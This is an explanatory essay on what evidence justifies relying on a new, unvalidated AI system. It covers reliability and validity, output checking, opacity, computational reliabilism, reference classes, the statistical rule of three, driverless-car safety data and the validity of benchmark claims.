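# What evidence to require before relying on a new, unvalidated AI system

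## Reliance, reliability and validity: the basic ideas

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program that produces answers, predictions or actions that would otherwise require human judgement. Most current systems learn to do this from large collections of examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Developers often release new systems, and people start using them before anyone outside the company has tested them for the job at hand. Such a system is unvalidated. It may be excellent, but its users have no independent evidence either way and must still decide whether to act on its output.

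People usually judge human experts by their credentials. A credential is a recognised body's certification that a person has met its requirements for a kind of work. The *Assessment Glossary* of the American National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) counts a licence as a credential. A licence is legal permission to practise, which a government agency usually grants. A newly released AI system tends to come with its developer's own test results but no credential.

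The problem looks different from one kind of system to another. Examples include a chatbot that advises patients about their symptoms, a car that drives itself on public roads, and an unreleased system that proves mathematical theorems.

### Relying on a system and merely using it

Relying on an output means acting on it or believing it without establishing its truth by other means. A doctor who asks a program to list possible causes of a patient's fever, then orders the blood test that would identify the cause, has consulted the program. If she prescribes treatment based on the program's answer without testing, she has relied on it. Someone who is only trying out a system asks it questions whose answers he already knows, and no decision depends on any single reply. A user can easily go from consulting a system to relying on it without noticing. If the doctor tests only for the conditions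 on the program's list, she is relying on the list to be complete.

Deference means adopting a source's judgement because that source made it, either in place of one's own reasons or alongside them. The word is most useful when a person has reasons of her own. For example, a radiologist defers to a program if she sees nothing on a scan but calls the patient back because the program marked a spot. She defers in part if she treats the mark as one reason among several.

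### The bathroom scale

Suppose a woman weighs 70 kg and her bathroom scale shows 73 every morning. The scale is perfectly consistent, meaning that repeated measurements give the same result. Reliability is how often a system's outputs are correct on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. If a reading counts as correct when it is within 1 kg of her true weight, this scale's reliability is zero. A second scale shows 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72 on five mornings. It is less consistent but more reliable, because three of its five readings are correct.

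The literature on testing uses "reliability" for the other idea. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, use it for the extent to which scores stay consistent when someone repeats the measurement. Classical test theory, the oldest framework they cover, even defines a person's "true score" as the average over repetitions, so the woman on the first scale would have a true score of 73. Bias, a systematic error, can lower validity without lowering this kind of reliability. In some calculations bias raises reliability, because the formula counts variation in the bias as real variation between people. A high "reliability coefficient" in a technical report therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the answers were right.

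Consistency also depends on what counts as a repetition, and Lee and Harris stress that no single choice is correct. They imagine an investigator who wants to know whether applicants to a degree programme would keep their rank order with different questions on a different day. A coefficient from one sitting leaves out variation between days, so it probably makes the scores look steadier than they are. Graders add variation too. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the testing standards that the American Educational Research Association issued with other bodies, treats differences between qualified raters as a source of error. With a chatbot, a repetition could mean asking the identical question again, rewording the question, or giving the same answer to a second grader.

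If the woman now has an accurate scale that correctly shows 70 kg, she still can't tell from the reading whether she is fit, since a distance runner and someone who never exercises can both weigh 70 kg. Using the reading to judge fitness lacks validity. Validity is whether the evidence supports the particular claim drawn from a test score or an output, for the intended use. The property a test is meant to measure, as distinct from the score, is called the construct. The scale measures weight, and fitness is a different construct.

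Validity in this sense is a property of claims, not instruments. AERA's *Validity*, another chapter of the same standards, calls it incorrect to speak without qualification of "the validity of the test". Its example is a mathematics test that could be used to place a student in a course, endorse a diploma or inform a college admissions decision. Each use makes a different claim about the student, and each claim needs its own support. Textbooks differ slightly on how to apply the term. In Macmillan's *Measurements, accurate and inaccurate*, a scale that always reads three pounds too high is a valid though inaccurate way to measure weight. Navarro and Foxcroft's statistics textbook describes someone who steps on the scales holding a sack of potatoes, and calls the consistently wrong reading invalid. The disagreement mostly disappears once one asks which claim the reading supports. If a scale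 always reads 3 kg too high, a reading of 73 kg is poor evidence that a woman weighs 73 kg, but a 2 kg drop in her readings since March is good evidence that she has lost that much.

In a less innocent example, a high score did not support the claim made from it. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a program that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted. By Durán's account, the program sorted about 95% correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, roughly what tossing a coin would give, which suggests that the first result did not come from the program memorising its data. They went on to announce a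 law about the faces of non-criminals. Durán replies that, however well the program sorted, they had no justification for believing anyone a criminal from facial traits alone. He treats this as a failure of reliability, in a broad sense that covers scientific practice as well as accuracy. It seems clearer to call it a failure of validity, because the claim was about criminality as something visible in a face, while the labels the program matched recorded only who had come to the attention of the police and courts.

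Durán also wonders whether the accuracy would hold up on a larger and more varied set of photographs. This is a doubt about external validity, or whether a finding holds for people, places and times other than those tested. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) recounts a well-known engineering example, the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. The engineers reused navigation software that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity exceeded the largest number that one part of the software could store. The error threw the rocket off course, and about 37 seconds after launch it began to break up and destroyed itself. The software's good record on Ariane 4 was genuine, but it described performance under Ariane 4's conditions. A reliability figure therefore means little until someone names the task and the conditions.

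### Two ways to trust an output

People can come to trust an AI system's output in two ways. In system validation, they test the system on a sample of cases in order to trust its outputs on new ones. In output checking, they establish that one particular output is correct, whatever produced it.

Computer scientists have worked out the second route in some detail. *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* (2008) traces it to the mid-1980s, when Blum, Kannan and others began to judge a program's correctness one input at a time instead of trying to verify the whole program. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) advocate programs that return a "witness" with each answer, an easily checked proof that the answer is right. Their first teaching example, about colouring the points of a network, can be restated as a dinner party. A host has two tables and a list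 of pairs of guests who have quarrelled, and she wants to know whether she can seat every such pair at separate tables. An ordinary program returns only yes or no, so she has to decide whether to believe it without a proof to check.

A certifying program also returns evidence that the host can check. If the answer is yes, it gives her a seating plan, and she can go down her list to confirm that every quarrelling pair is split. If the answer is no, it gives her a ring made up of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Suppose Ann has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Cara with Ann. If Ann sits at the first table, Ben must sit at the second, which puts Cara back at the first with Ann, so no plan can work. The host only has to see that this ring rules out every plan. She does not have to know that such a ring exists whenever the seating is impossible, or how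 the program found it.

Output checking therefore needs no trust in the source. The reasoning from the ring to the conclusion doesn't depend on the program, so it would be just as sound if the program were full of bugs or had found the ring by luck. Since reliance means acting without establishing the truth by other means, a person who has checked an output no longer relies on the system for it. If a second program does the checking, someone still has to vouch for that program. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* describes the advantage: only the checker, which is much simpler, needs careful examination.

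However, many outputs come with no witness. McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms but concede that for many problems nobody has yet found one. The difficulty is greater outside mathematics and computing. A forecast that a patient will be alive in five years has no certificate that her doctor could inspect today, and a passenger in a self-driving car approaching a junction has no time to inspect anything.

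For such outputs people fall back on system validation, which has its own weaknesses. McConnell and colleagues point out that testers use inputs whose correct outputs they already know from some other source, and that they usually cannot test every possible input, so they can miss errors. Validation therefore depends on output checking, because the right answers for the sample have to come from a person, a laboratory or the passage of time. The result is an estimate of how often the system is right. If a system was right on 95% of a sample, and the new cases resemble the sample, about one new output in twenty will be wrong, but the user cannot tell from that figure which ones. Checking an output can settle whether it is correct, but on its own provides little evidence about the next one.

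### Opacity

Opacity makes it hard to check an AI system more directly, by following its steps to see whether they make sense. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), the usual starting point, defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a time t if that person "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity thus depends on the person and the time. A payroll program may be opaque to the clerk who runs it but not to the engineer who wrote it, and the clerk could change that by studying the program, whereas study cannot remove essential opacity. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, which go through too many steps too fast for any person or team to retrace. The description fits the billions of arithmetical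 operations behind a chatbot's reply at least as well.

For Humphreys, which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process and even on the person. One mathematician needs a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the definition too narrow and treats opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. His point has some force for AI, because engineers can print every number inside a system and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer.

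Opacity alone does not rule out justified reliance on an AI system, because system validation and output checking both work on opaque systems. It does remove one way of noticing that something has gone wrong, so reliance depends more on evidence from outside the system. Humphreys notes that philosophers of science have long asked whether a user must know what happens inside an instrument, between input and output, before trusting its display. Durán thinks this knowledge is unnecessary. Under his computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, and the grounds for calling the algorithm reliable can lie outside it, in tests, expert competence and established scientific practice. Defenders of transparency want the justification to come from the algorithm's inner workings.

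### Who must show what, and how strongly

People often have to decide on incomplete evidence. Lawyers use two concepts for this, which people who argue about AI often confuse. The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever bears it loses if they fail to do so. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* explains that in a criminal trial the prosecution bears the burden, and the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts refuse to put a number on that standard, though writers often assume a probability of 0.9 or 0.95 for the sake of discussion. In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show only that the claim is more probable than not, meaning a probability above 0.5.

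Evidence that makes a claim 70% probable would thus be enough to win a civil case but not a criminal one, although in both the burden of proof lies on the side that brings the case. The effect of changing who bears the burden is clearest when there is hardly any evidence. Suppose nobody has tested a medical chatbot. A hospital won't use it if the developer has to show that it is safe, but will use it if critics have to show that it is dangerous.

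### Errors and odds

A system that sorts cases into yes and no can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a yes when the correct answer is no, and a false negative is a no when the correct answer is yes. The false positive rate is the share of cases that should be no but that the system marks yes, out of all cases that should be no. The false negative rate is the share of cases that should be yes but that the system marks no, out of all cases that should be yes. The two rates can differ a great deal, and a single accuracy figure does not show the difference because it combines both kinds of error.

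Two further quantities determine how much a yes should change anyone's mind. The prior probability is the probability of the claim before the evidence in question is counted. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the ratio with a blood type that matches the accused's. If he is guilty, a match is certain. If he is innocent and half of the possible suspects share the type, the probability of a match is 0.5, so the ratio is 2. If only a quarter share it, the ratio is 4, and the match is stronger evidence.

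Bayes' rule joins the two quantities, most simply in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a hypothetical program screens for a disease that 1 person in 100 has. It flags 90% of people who are ill (a false negative rate of 10%) and 5% of people who are healthy (a false positive rate of 5%). A flag is therefore 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18 times as likely for an ill person as for a healthy one. This raises the odds of illness from 1:99 to 18:99, which is a probability of 18 ÷ (18 + 99), or about 15%. Most of the people the program flags are healthy, even though it errs on only about one person in twenty. Among patients with symptoms, of whom perhaps 1 in 5 has the disease, the same flag raises the odds from 1:4 to 18:4, a probability of about 82%.

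The rule multiplies odds, not probabilities, though the encyclopedia's wording is imprecise on this point. Multiplying a prior probability of 0.2 by 18 would give 3.6, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

A likelihood ratio is easy to calculate once the figures are known, but getting them is hard. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has the necessary figures for most evidence in court, and where figures exist they depend on the comparison group. The share of people with a given blood type, for example, may differ between a country, a street and a prison. A medical program's error rates can likewise differ between one hospital's patients and another's. If the system is unvalidated, nobody independent has measured either error rate for any group of patients, so a doctor who sees the flag does not know whether to multiply her odds by 18 or by something close to 1.

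## What a record of correct outputs can show

A commuter relies on a bus because it has always come on time, and she doesn't need to know how the engine works. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, use the bus as an example of reliance, which they distinguish from trust. On their account, people are disappointed when their reliance fails but may feel betrayed when their trust does. Most users of an AI system likewise cannot follow its workings, so they go by how often it has been right.

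### Computational reliabilism

The philosophical case for judging a system by its results starts from process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a good cup that a bad machine made by luck is little reason to expect another.

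In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) based the computational reliabilism described earlier on this idea and applied it to computer simulations. Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning. He adds that reliability is a propensity and not merely a track record. A fair coin can land heads five times in a row without any special tendency to do so, and a poor program can likewise get five answers right. The record can be weak or strong evidence of the propensity.

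Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman by requiring anyone who claims that a method is reliable to give reasons, a difference that matters a great deal for unvalidated systems. Suppose a nurse uses a new program that is right 99% of the time, though no one has any evidence of this. Under Goldman's theory, the beliefs she forms from its output are justified because the process is reliable, whether or not she knows it. But she cannot meet Durán and Formanek's requirement, so she cannot defend her reliance on the program.

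The reasons need support too. Durán and Formanek mention simulations of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which start by placing households at random. If the random-number generator is faulty, the results are worthless, so a researcher needs grounds for trusting the generator as well as the simulation. They admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

### Where the reasons come from

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of use, and expert knowledge.

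Verification means checking whether a program correctly carries out the mathematics its designers intended, and validation means checking whether its results match the world. Suppose engineers write a program that predicts a river's height from equations of flow. They verify it by confirming that it solves the equations accurately, and validate it by comparing its predictions with readings from a gauge. Durán and Formanek regard these methods as the strongest of the four sources, because they rest on mathematics and measurement. A system that has learned from examples usually has no such equations behind it, so verification can show that its code runs as intended, but evidence that its answers are right must come mostly from validation.

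Robustness analysis tests whether differently built models produce the same result. Durán and Formanek cite a study in which Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people and their contacts, and the other divided the population into areas linked by travel. The two produced similar timing for the epidemic's peak, though the area model had 5–10% more of the population affected. Durán and Formanek take the agreement as good reason to believe the timing. However, both simulations used the same starting conditions, and agreement between models cannot reveal an error in something they share. The same caution applies when two chatbots trained on much the same text give the same answer.

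The history of use includes failures as well as successes, and it is often the history of a technique rather than of a particular program. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. It used a long-established search method, and he counts that method's past success in the system's favour. He also cites a failure, Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. Its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from doing harm. Programmers learned from such cases what to avoid. But a program can use a good method and still be bad, and Durán and Formanek warn that a method that has worked well in one field may fail in another.

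Experts choose a model's assumptions and judge whether its results are plausible. Durán and Formanek call this a rather weak source of evidence by itself, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic. They make an exception for fields such as climate science, where data are too scarce to rely mainly on validation. A plausibility check also misses errors that produce plausible results.

Durán and Formanek do not measure how much each source contributes. Durán's later version sorts the evidence into technical performance, scientific practice and scrutiny by wider communities, but gives no way to measure their contributions either. Critics doubt that evidence from outside the system is enough. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, argues among other things that a machine's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. The objection is plausible for rare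 failures, because an engineer may foresee them from a system's design long before they appear in a record.

A newly released AI system is weak on most of these criteria. It has no track record, though its techniques may have one, and only its developer has validated it. Outsiders who want better evidence must decide whose use of the system to record, and on which cases, and then start their own record.

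### The user is part of the process

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that Durán and Formanek attribute reliability to the computation alone. A computer produces an output, and a person then reads it and forms a belief. If the theory is about justified beliefs, the process that has to be reliable includes the person.

One example comes from KIARA, a German project to develop a robot that helps emergency services deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. The robot's camera software might label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced police officer could easily take this to mean that the object is a door beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the software's limits will be more careful. The robot also maps radiation, but the map works for radiation from solid objects, and a contaminated laboratory may contain other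 sources. An officer who doesn't know this can draw a false conclusion even when the map is working as designed.

Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose a novice and a trained operator see the same 1,000 labels from the robot, of which 900 are right. The novice believes every label, so 90% of his beliefs are true. The operator knows that the robot labels objects poorly in smoke, so he ignores the 150 labels made there, of which 80 are wrong. He believes the other 850, of which 20 are wrong, so about 98% of his beliefs are true.

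Schmidt and Blatt call the machine's own accuracy "computer reliability", as opposed to "human-computer reliability", and allow that it may be the right thing to measure when a fully automated machine acts without anyone forming a belief. Durán has moved some way towards them. In his defence of reliabilism he writes that the process is broader than the algorithm and includes the setting in which people design, use and maintain it. The objection therefore doesn't refute computational reliabilism, but it changes what testers should count. A hospital needs results from its own nurses using the system, because a trial with the developer's engineers at the controls only shows how reliable it is when engineers use it.

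Few users could compile such a record themselves. Schmidt and Blatt, who also hold that the required rate of true beliefs rises with the moral stakes, want independent certifiers to test the machine and its users together and to check the users' training. The certifiers would need what they call a construction model, which lists the system's main parts, how these interact, the problems its developers expect and the precautions they have taken. Schmidt and Blatt partly agree with Alvarado here, since such a list describes the inside of the system.

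### A record on which cases?

Every record covers some class of cases, and any single case belongs to many classes. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the generality problem. *The generality problem for reliabilism* (PhilPapers) gives the example of someone who believes she is looking at a computer. Her belief comes from vision, from vision in favourable conditions, and from vision in favourable conditions at this very place and time. Vision in general is moderately reliable, and vision in favourable conditions is highly reliable. The narrowest description fits only this one belief, so its reliability is 100% if the belief is true and 0% if it is false, which only restates whether the belief is true.

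The choice of class can matter to a patient. Suppose a program judges 1,000 photographs of skin marks and gets 60 wrong, a failure rate of 6%. It gets 36 of the 900 photographs of light skin wrong (4%) and 24 of the 100 photographs of dark skin wrong (24%). The 6% figure is true but misleading for a patient with dark skin. Suppose also that five of the photographs show dark skin on the sole of the foot and the program gets all five right, so the failure rate for that class is zero. If the patient's own mark is on the sole of her foot, it is not obvious whether she should go by 6%, 24% or zero.

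Conee and Feldman argued in 1998 that the method for choosing a class must be principled, which rules out picking whichever class gives the answer one already favours. They were criticising philosophers, but a company does the same thing when it chooses its test category after seeing the results. Statisticians have long had a similar difficulty. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, writes that it arises whenever someone applies statistical evidence to an individual. According to PhilArchive's summary of the debate, no solution so far has won general agreement.

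The problem is sharper for AI systems, which, as Buijsman (2024) points out in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, are typically reliable over a substantial local range of inputs but unreliable over all possible inputs. An image classifier can do well on ordinary photographs, but most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless noise to which it would still attach a label. Counting those against it seems unfair, so Buijsman rejects measuring reliability over all possible inputs. He also argues that describing the process more finely does not solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* makes a related distinction between local reliability, in situations close to the one at hand, and global reliability, across all or many of a method's uses.

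Durán accepts that some algorithms are reliable only locally and gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments. He reports that it did well in the United States, although IBM exaggerated its success. In South Korea and Denmark, he says, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' judgement. This is imperfect evidence that Watson was wrong, because the doctors could have been wrong instead. Still, it gives a hospital in Seoul good reason not to rely on Watson's record in the United States.

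In practice, testers don't need a general solution if they name the class before they count. They should define it by features that a user can see before anyone knows whether the output is right. "Photographs of dark skin" is such a class, unlike "photographs of the kind the program handles well". If testers have reason to expect a difference between two groups, they should report them separately. A narrower class contains fewer cases, and the next calculation shows how serious a drawback that is.

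### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on a share p of the cases in the chosen class. Suppose also that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in another. The probability that one output is correct is 1 − p, and the probability that n outputs in a row are correct is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. If that probability is 5% or less, a clean run would be surprising, so the run is good evidence that the failure rate is lower than p. The condition is

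(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The condition therefore becomes

n ≥ 3/p, approximately

According to statisticians' rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. It takes 300 trials without a failure to support a claim that the system fails less than 1% of the time, and 30,000 to support a claim of less than 1 in 10,000. Someone who has asked a chatbot twenty questions and found no mistakes can rule out only failure rates above about 15%. The patient's five photographs of feet are too few for this approximation, but the exact formula rules out only rates above 45%, so the absence of failures was almost no evidence that the system was reliable.

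A single failure raises the requirement considerably. Testers now need the probability of *at most one* failure to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

For p = 1% this takes about 474 trials instead of 300. The table gives the approximate number of trials for 95% confidence.

| Claim about the failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 474 | 630 |
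| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |

"95% confidence" here means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would produce 300 clean trials at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of having a lower failure rate, because that also depends on how probable a lower rate was before testing. Suppose that nine in ten new programs of a certain kind fail on 1% of cases and that one in ten practically never fails. Before testing, the odds that a given program is one of the good ones are 1:9. A clean run of 300 is about 20 times as probable for a good program as for a bad one, so even this strong evidence raises the odds only to 20:9, a probability of about 69%.

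The arithmetic also gives every failure the same weight. Humphreys argues that one serious enough error can justify no longer calling a system reliable, even if it hardly changes the failure rate. Durán replies that it depends on whether the error was a random glitch or a systematic fault. His test is to run the program at least twice under roughly the same conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic. The test is less helpful when the error does not recur, because chatbot output is normally partly random and a systematic flaw may show up in only some runs. Durán also concedes that some events, such as a rocket launch, cannot be rerun.

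Humphreys points out that one failure can reveal a whole class of failures, which a failure count does not show. Durán retells a case in which a program mistook a husky for a wolf because of snow in the background. Anyone who understands that error can predict that the program will make it again with other huskies photographed in snow. The sensible response is to test such cases separately.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

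The rule of three requires impractically long tests for software that can kill people. Aviation engineers have long aimed for about one catastrophic failure per billion hours in the most critical aircraft systems. To show that a system meets this target, they would need 3 billion hours of operation without a catastrophic failure. That would take one copy about 340,000 years, or a thousand copies running day and night about 340 years.

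Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no feasible amount of testing could establish such a low failure rate. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. This helps greatly if the versions fail independently, but establishing that independence would take an equally infeasible amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explained in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that if all one knows about a program is that it has run for a certain time without failing, it has roughly an even chance of running for the same time again. A year without failure is thus weak support for a claim about the next thousand years. Both papers show that confidence in aircraft software must come largely from other evidence,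 such as how engineers designed and analysed it, though neither shows that the software is unsafe.

Kalra and Paddock did the corresponding calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

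Companies have since put driverless cars on public roads and published some of the results. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) examine three kinds of American data and argue that people often use them to make comparisons the data cannot support.

California's disengagement reports are the oldest of the three. Under the original rules, companies testing on the state's roads reported their mileage and each disengagement, broadly an occasion when a human driver had to take over from the system. Disengagements per mile are a poor basis for ranking companies, because a company testing in a crowded city centre may have a better system but a worse figure than one testing on wide suburban roads. The reports also left out private roads, simulation and some driving outside California, and later rule changes make it harder to compare figures over time.

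Crash reports come closer to what people care about. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report certain crashes. According to Lin and colleagues, the reports may be incomplete or unverified, several can describe the same crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others. Most importantly, the reports do not give the miles driven. A fleet with 50 crashes in 10 million miles has half the crash rate of a fleet with 10 crashes in 1 million miles, but a list of crashes alone makes it look five times worse.

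Lin and colleagues regard studies that do count miles as stronger evidence. Their main example is an analysis by Kusano and colleagues, which compared 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo cars with no human driver to benchmarks for human drivers. Even if nobody had died in those miles, by the rule of three we could only conclude that the death rate was below about 42 per 100 million miles, nearly forty times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Kusano and colleagues later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles, covering driving through January 2025, and found significantly fewer injury crashes than the human benchmarks. Injuries are common enough to compare over that distance, but deaths are too rare, since at Kalra and Paddock's rate one would expect fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles of human driving.

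Such results also depend on how well the human benchmark matches the streets, weather and road types where the cars drove. Waymo, which runs the cars, holds the most complete data and has an interest in the outcome. Lin and colleagues do not conclude that Waymo's analysis is invalid, since outsiders could not have done it without Waymo's mileage data, but they ask for open methods and independent replication where feasible. Their article contains no new crash data and does not show that driverless cars are dangerous. The evidence suggests that Waymo's cars have a good record on injuries where they drive, but mileage alone has not yet settled the question of deaths.

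### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three works only if the system stays the same, new cases resemble the tested ones, the trials are independent and someone notices every failure. AI systems often violate all four conditions.

Developers regularly replace a model with a new version, sometimes under the same name, and the old record covers only the old version. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 outputs a day and wants to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. It needs a month without a failure. If the developer updates the model every two weeks, each version gets at most 14,000 trials, which can support only a rate below about 1 in 4,700, even if none fail. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would have to run unchanged software for over twelve years. An old record still has some value if there is reason to think the update did not change the relevant behaviour, but the user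 then depends on that reason as well as on the record. Rerunning the old test cases is a good precaution, though it counts for less if the developer used them to tune the new version.

New inputs can make a system's past record a poor guide to its future performance, even if the software stays the same. Durán describes a face recognition program that works well until a pandemic puts masks on people. Suppose it fails on every masked face. If one face in a thousand was masked during testing, masks caused a failure rate of 0.1%. When three faces in ten are masked, that rate is 30%. Unusual inputs can also be less obvious than masks. Durán discusses NarxCare, an American program that scores patients for their risk of misusing pain medication. It wrongly flagged a woman as a drug misuser because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Testers who had not thought of pets would have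 had no reason to look for such patients.

Overlapping trials also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose testers write 30 questions and reword each one ten times, which makes 300 trials. If the system always gets either all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong, the testers have only 30 independent trials, and a result with no failures supports a failure rate below about 10%, not 1%. Similarly, ten copies of one program examining a scan add almost nothing to the opinion of a single copy because they share every flaw, whereas ten doctors have different training and tend to make somewhat different mistakes. A thousand identical cars can build up mileage quickly, but if they all drive in the same city in dry weather, that mileage won't reveal a flaw that appears only in snow.

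Finally, a record includes only the failures that somebody notices. If reviewers notice a share d of all failures, then n trials without a noticed failure put the true failure rate below about 3/(n × d). With 300 trials and reviewers who catch half the failures, the upper limit is 2% instead of 1%. If they catch one in ten, it is 10%. Reviewers are likely to miss the most failures on questions they could not have answered themselves, which is also where users need the system most. Relying on the system can make failures even harder to notice. Suppose a hospital uses a program to screen for cancer and sends only the flagged patients for a biopsy. It will soon learn about the false positives. But the patients whom the program wrongly passed as healthy go home, and their cases look like successes until symptoms appear, perhaps years later and at another hospital. To learn the false negative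 rate sooner, the hospital would have to do further tests on a random sample of the patients whom the program did not flag.

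## Whether a test score supports the claim made from it

Estimating a system's reliability from a record without failures assumes that the recorded cases are the kind the user cares about, and often they are not. A learner who gets full marks in a driving theory test has shown that she knows what the road signs mean. A company that hires her to drive a bus because of that mark is assuming that she also has skills the test did not measure, such as steering.

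Public claims about new AI systems are based largely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks test large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. A benchmark score can be accurate and still not support the conclusions that developers, journalists or buyers draw from it.

### Validity as an argument

Psychologists met this problem early because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. The classic treatment, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), holds that validity belongs to the claims drawn from a test, not to the test itself. The later testing standards take the same view, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Cronbach and Meehl's passage on this point with approval.

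On this view, evidence that a questionnaire measures anxiety builds gradually, as predictions about its scores are confirmed. If it measures anxiety, people should score higher just before surgery than a month later. Their scores should roughly match what their doctors observe, and should not simply reflect how well they read. Cronbach and Meehl called this set of expected relationships a nomological network. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that "reasoning" and similar AI constructs usually have no explicit network. It is therefore unclear what else a system with a high reasoning score should be able to do.

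Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), treated all evidence about a test's validity as part of construct validity, including the consequences of using the test. If schools select pupils by a multiple-choice test and teachers stop setting essays, Messick counts that as relevant to the test's validity. Lissitz and Samuelsen objected in 2007 that this blurs differences between uses of a test, and Salaudeen and colleagues largely agree with them. If scores in a mathematics olympiad reliably predict marks in linear algebra, a lecturer can use them for that purpose without settling what "mathematical reasoning" is. This approach seems more helpful to someone deciding whether to rely on an AI system, who mainly needs to know whether it will be right in her own work.

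Michael Kane turned the idea into a procedure, set out in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). Testers write down the whole argument from the answers to the decision, then look for evidence at each step. The steps go from the answers to a score, from that score to the expected score on similar questions, from test performance to real-life performance, and from there to a decision. The argument is only as strong as its weakest step, so adding a thousand exam questions doesn't strengthen a doubtful step from exams to real life.

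The named kinds of validity are different questions about such an argument. Content validity is whether the test covers the relevant material, which a driving theory test doesn't do if it has no questions about driving at night. Criterion validity is whether scores agree with an accepted standard, which can be another test taken at about the same time (concurrent validity) or a later outcome, such as crashes in the first year of driving (predictive validity).

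Construct validity is whether the test measures the intended property and only that property. A written driving test with long, awkward questions, for example, partly measures reading. To check construct validity, researchers examine whether scores agree with other measures of the same property (convergent validity) and differ from measures of other properties (discriminant validity). External validity is whether the result holds in other settings, which would be in doubt if a learner took the driving test in Britain and then drove in Greece. Salaudeen and colleagues follow Messick in adding consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using the test.

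### Starting from the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to AI by starting with the claim and asking what evidence it needs. They first ask whether the claim is about a construct or about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on the exercises in a particular textbook. They then ask whether the test measured what the claim is about. If it didn't, they ask whether the result supports the claim directly or only through a construct. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what the test measured.

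Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Salaudeen and colleagues find it fairly reasonable to infer that it can also solve textbook linear algebra exercises, because the two kinds of problem require related techniques. They find much less support for the claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, who also has common sense, adapts to unfamiliar problems and monitors her own thinking.

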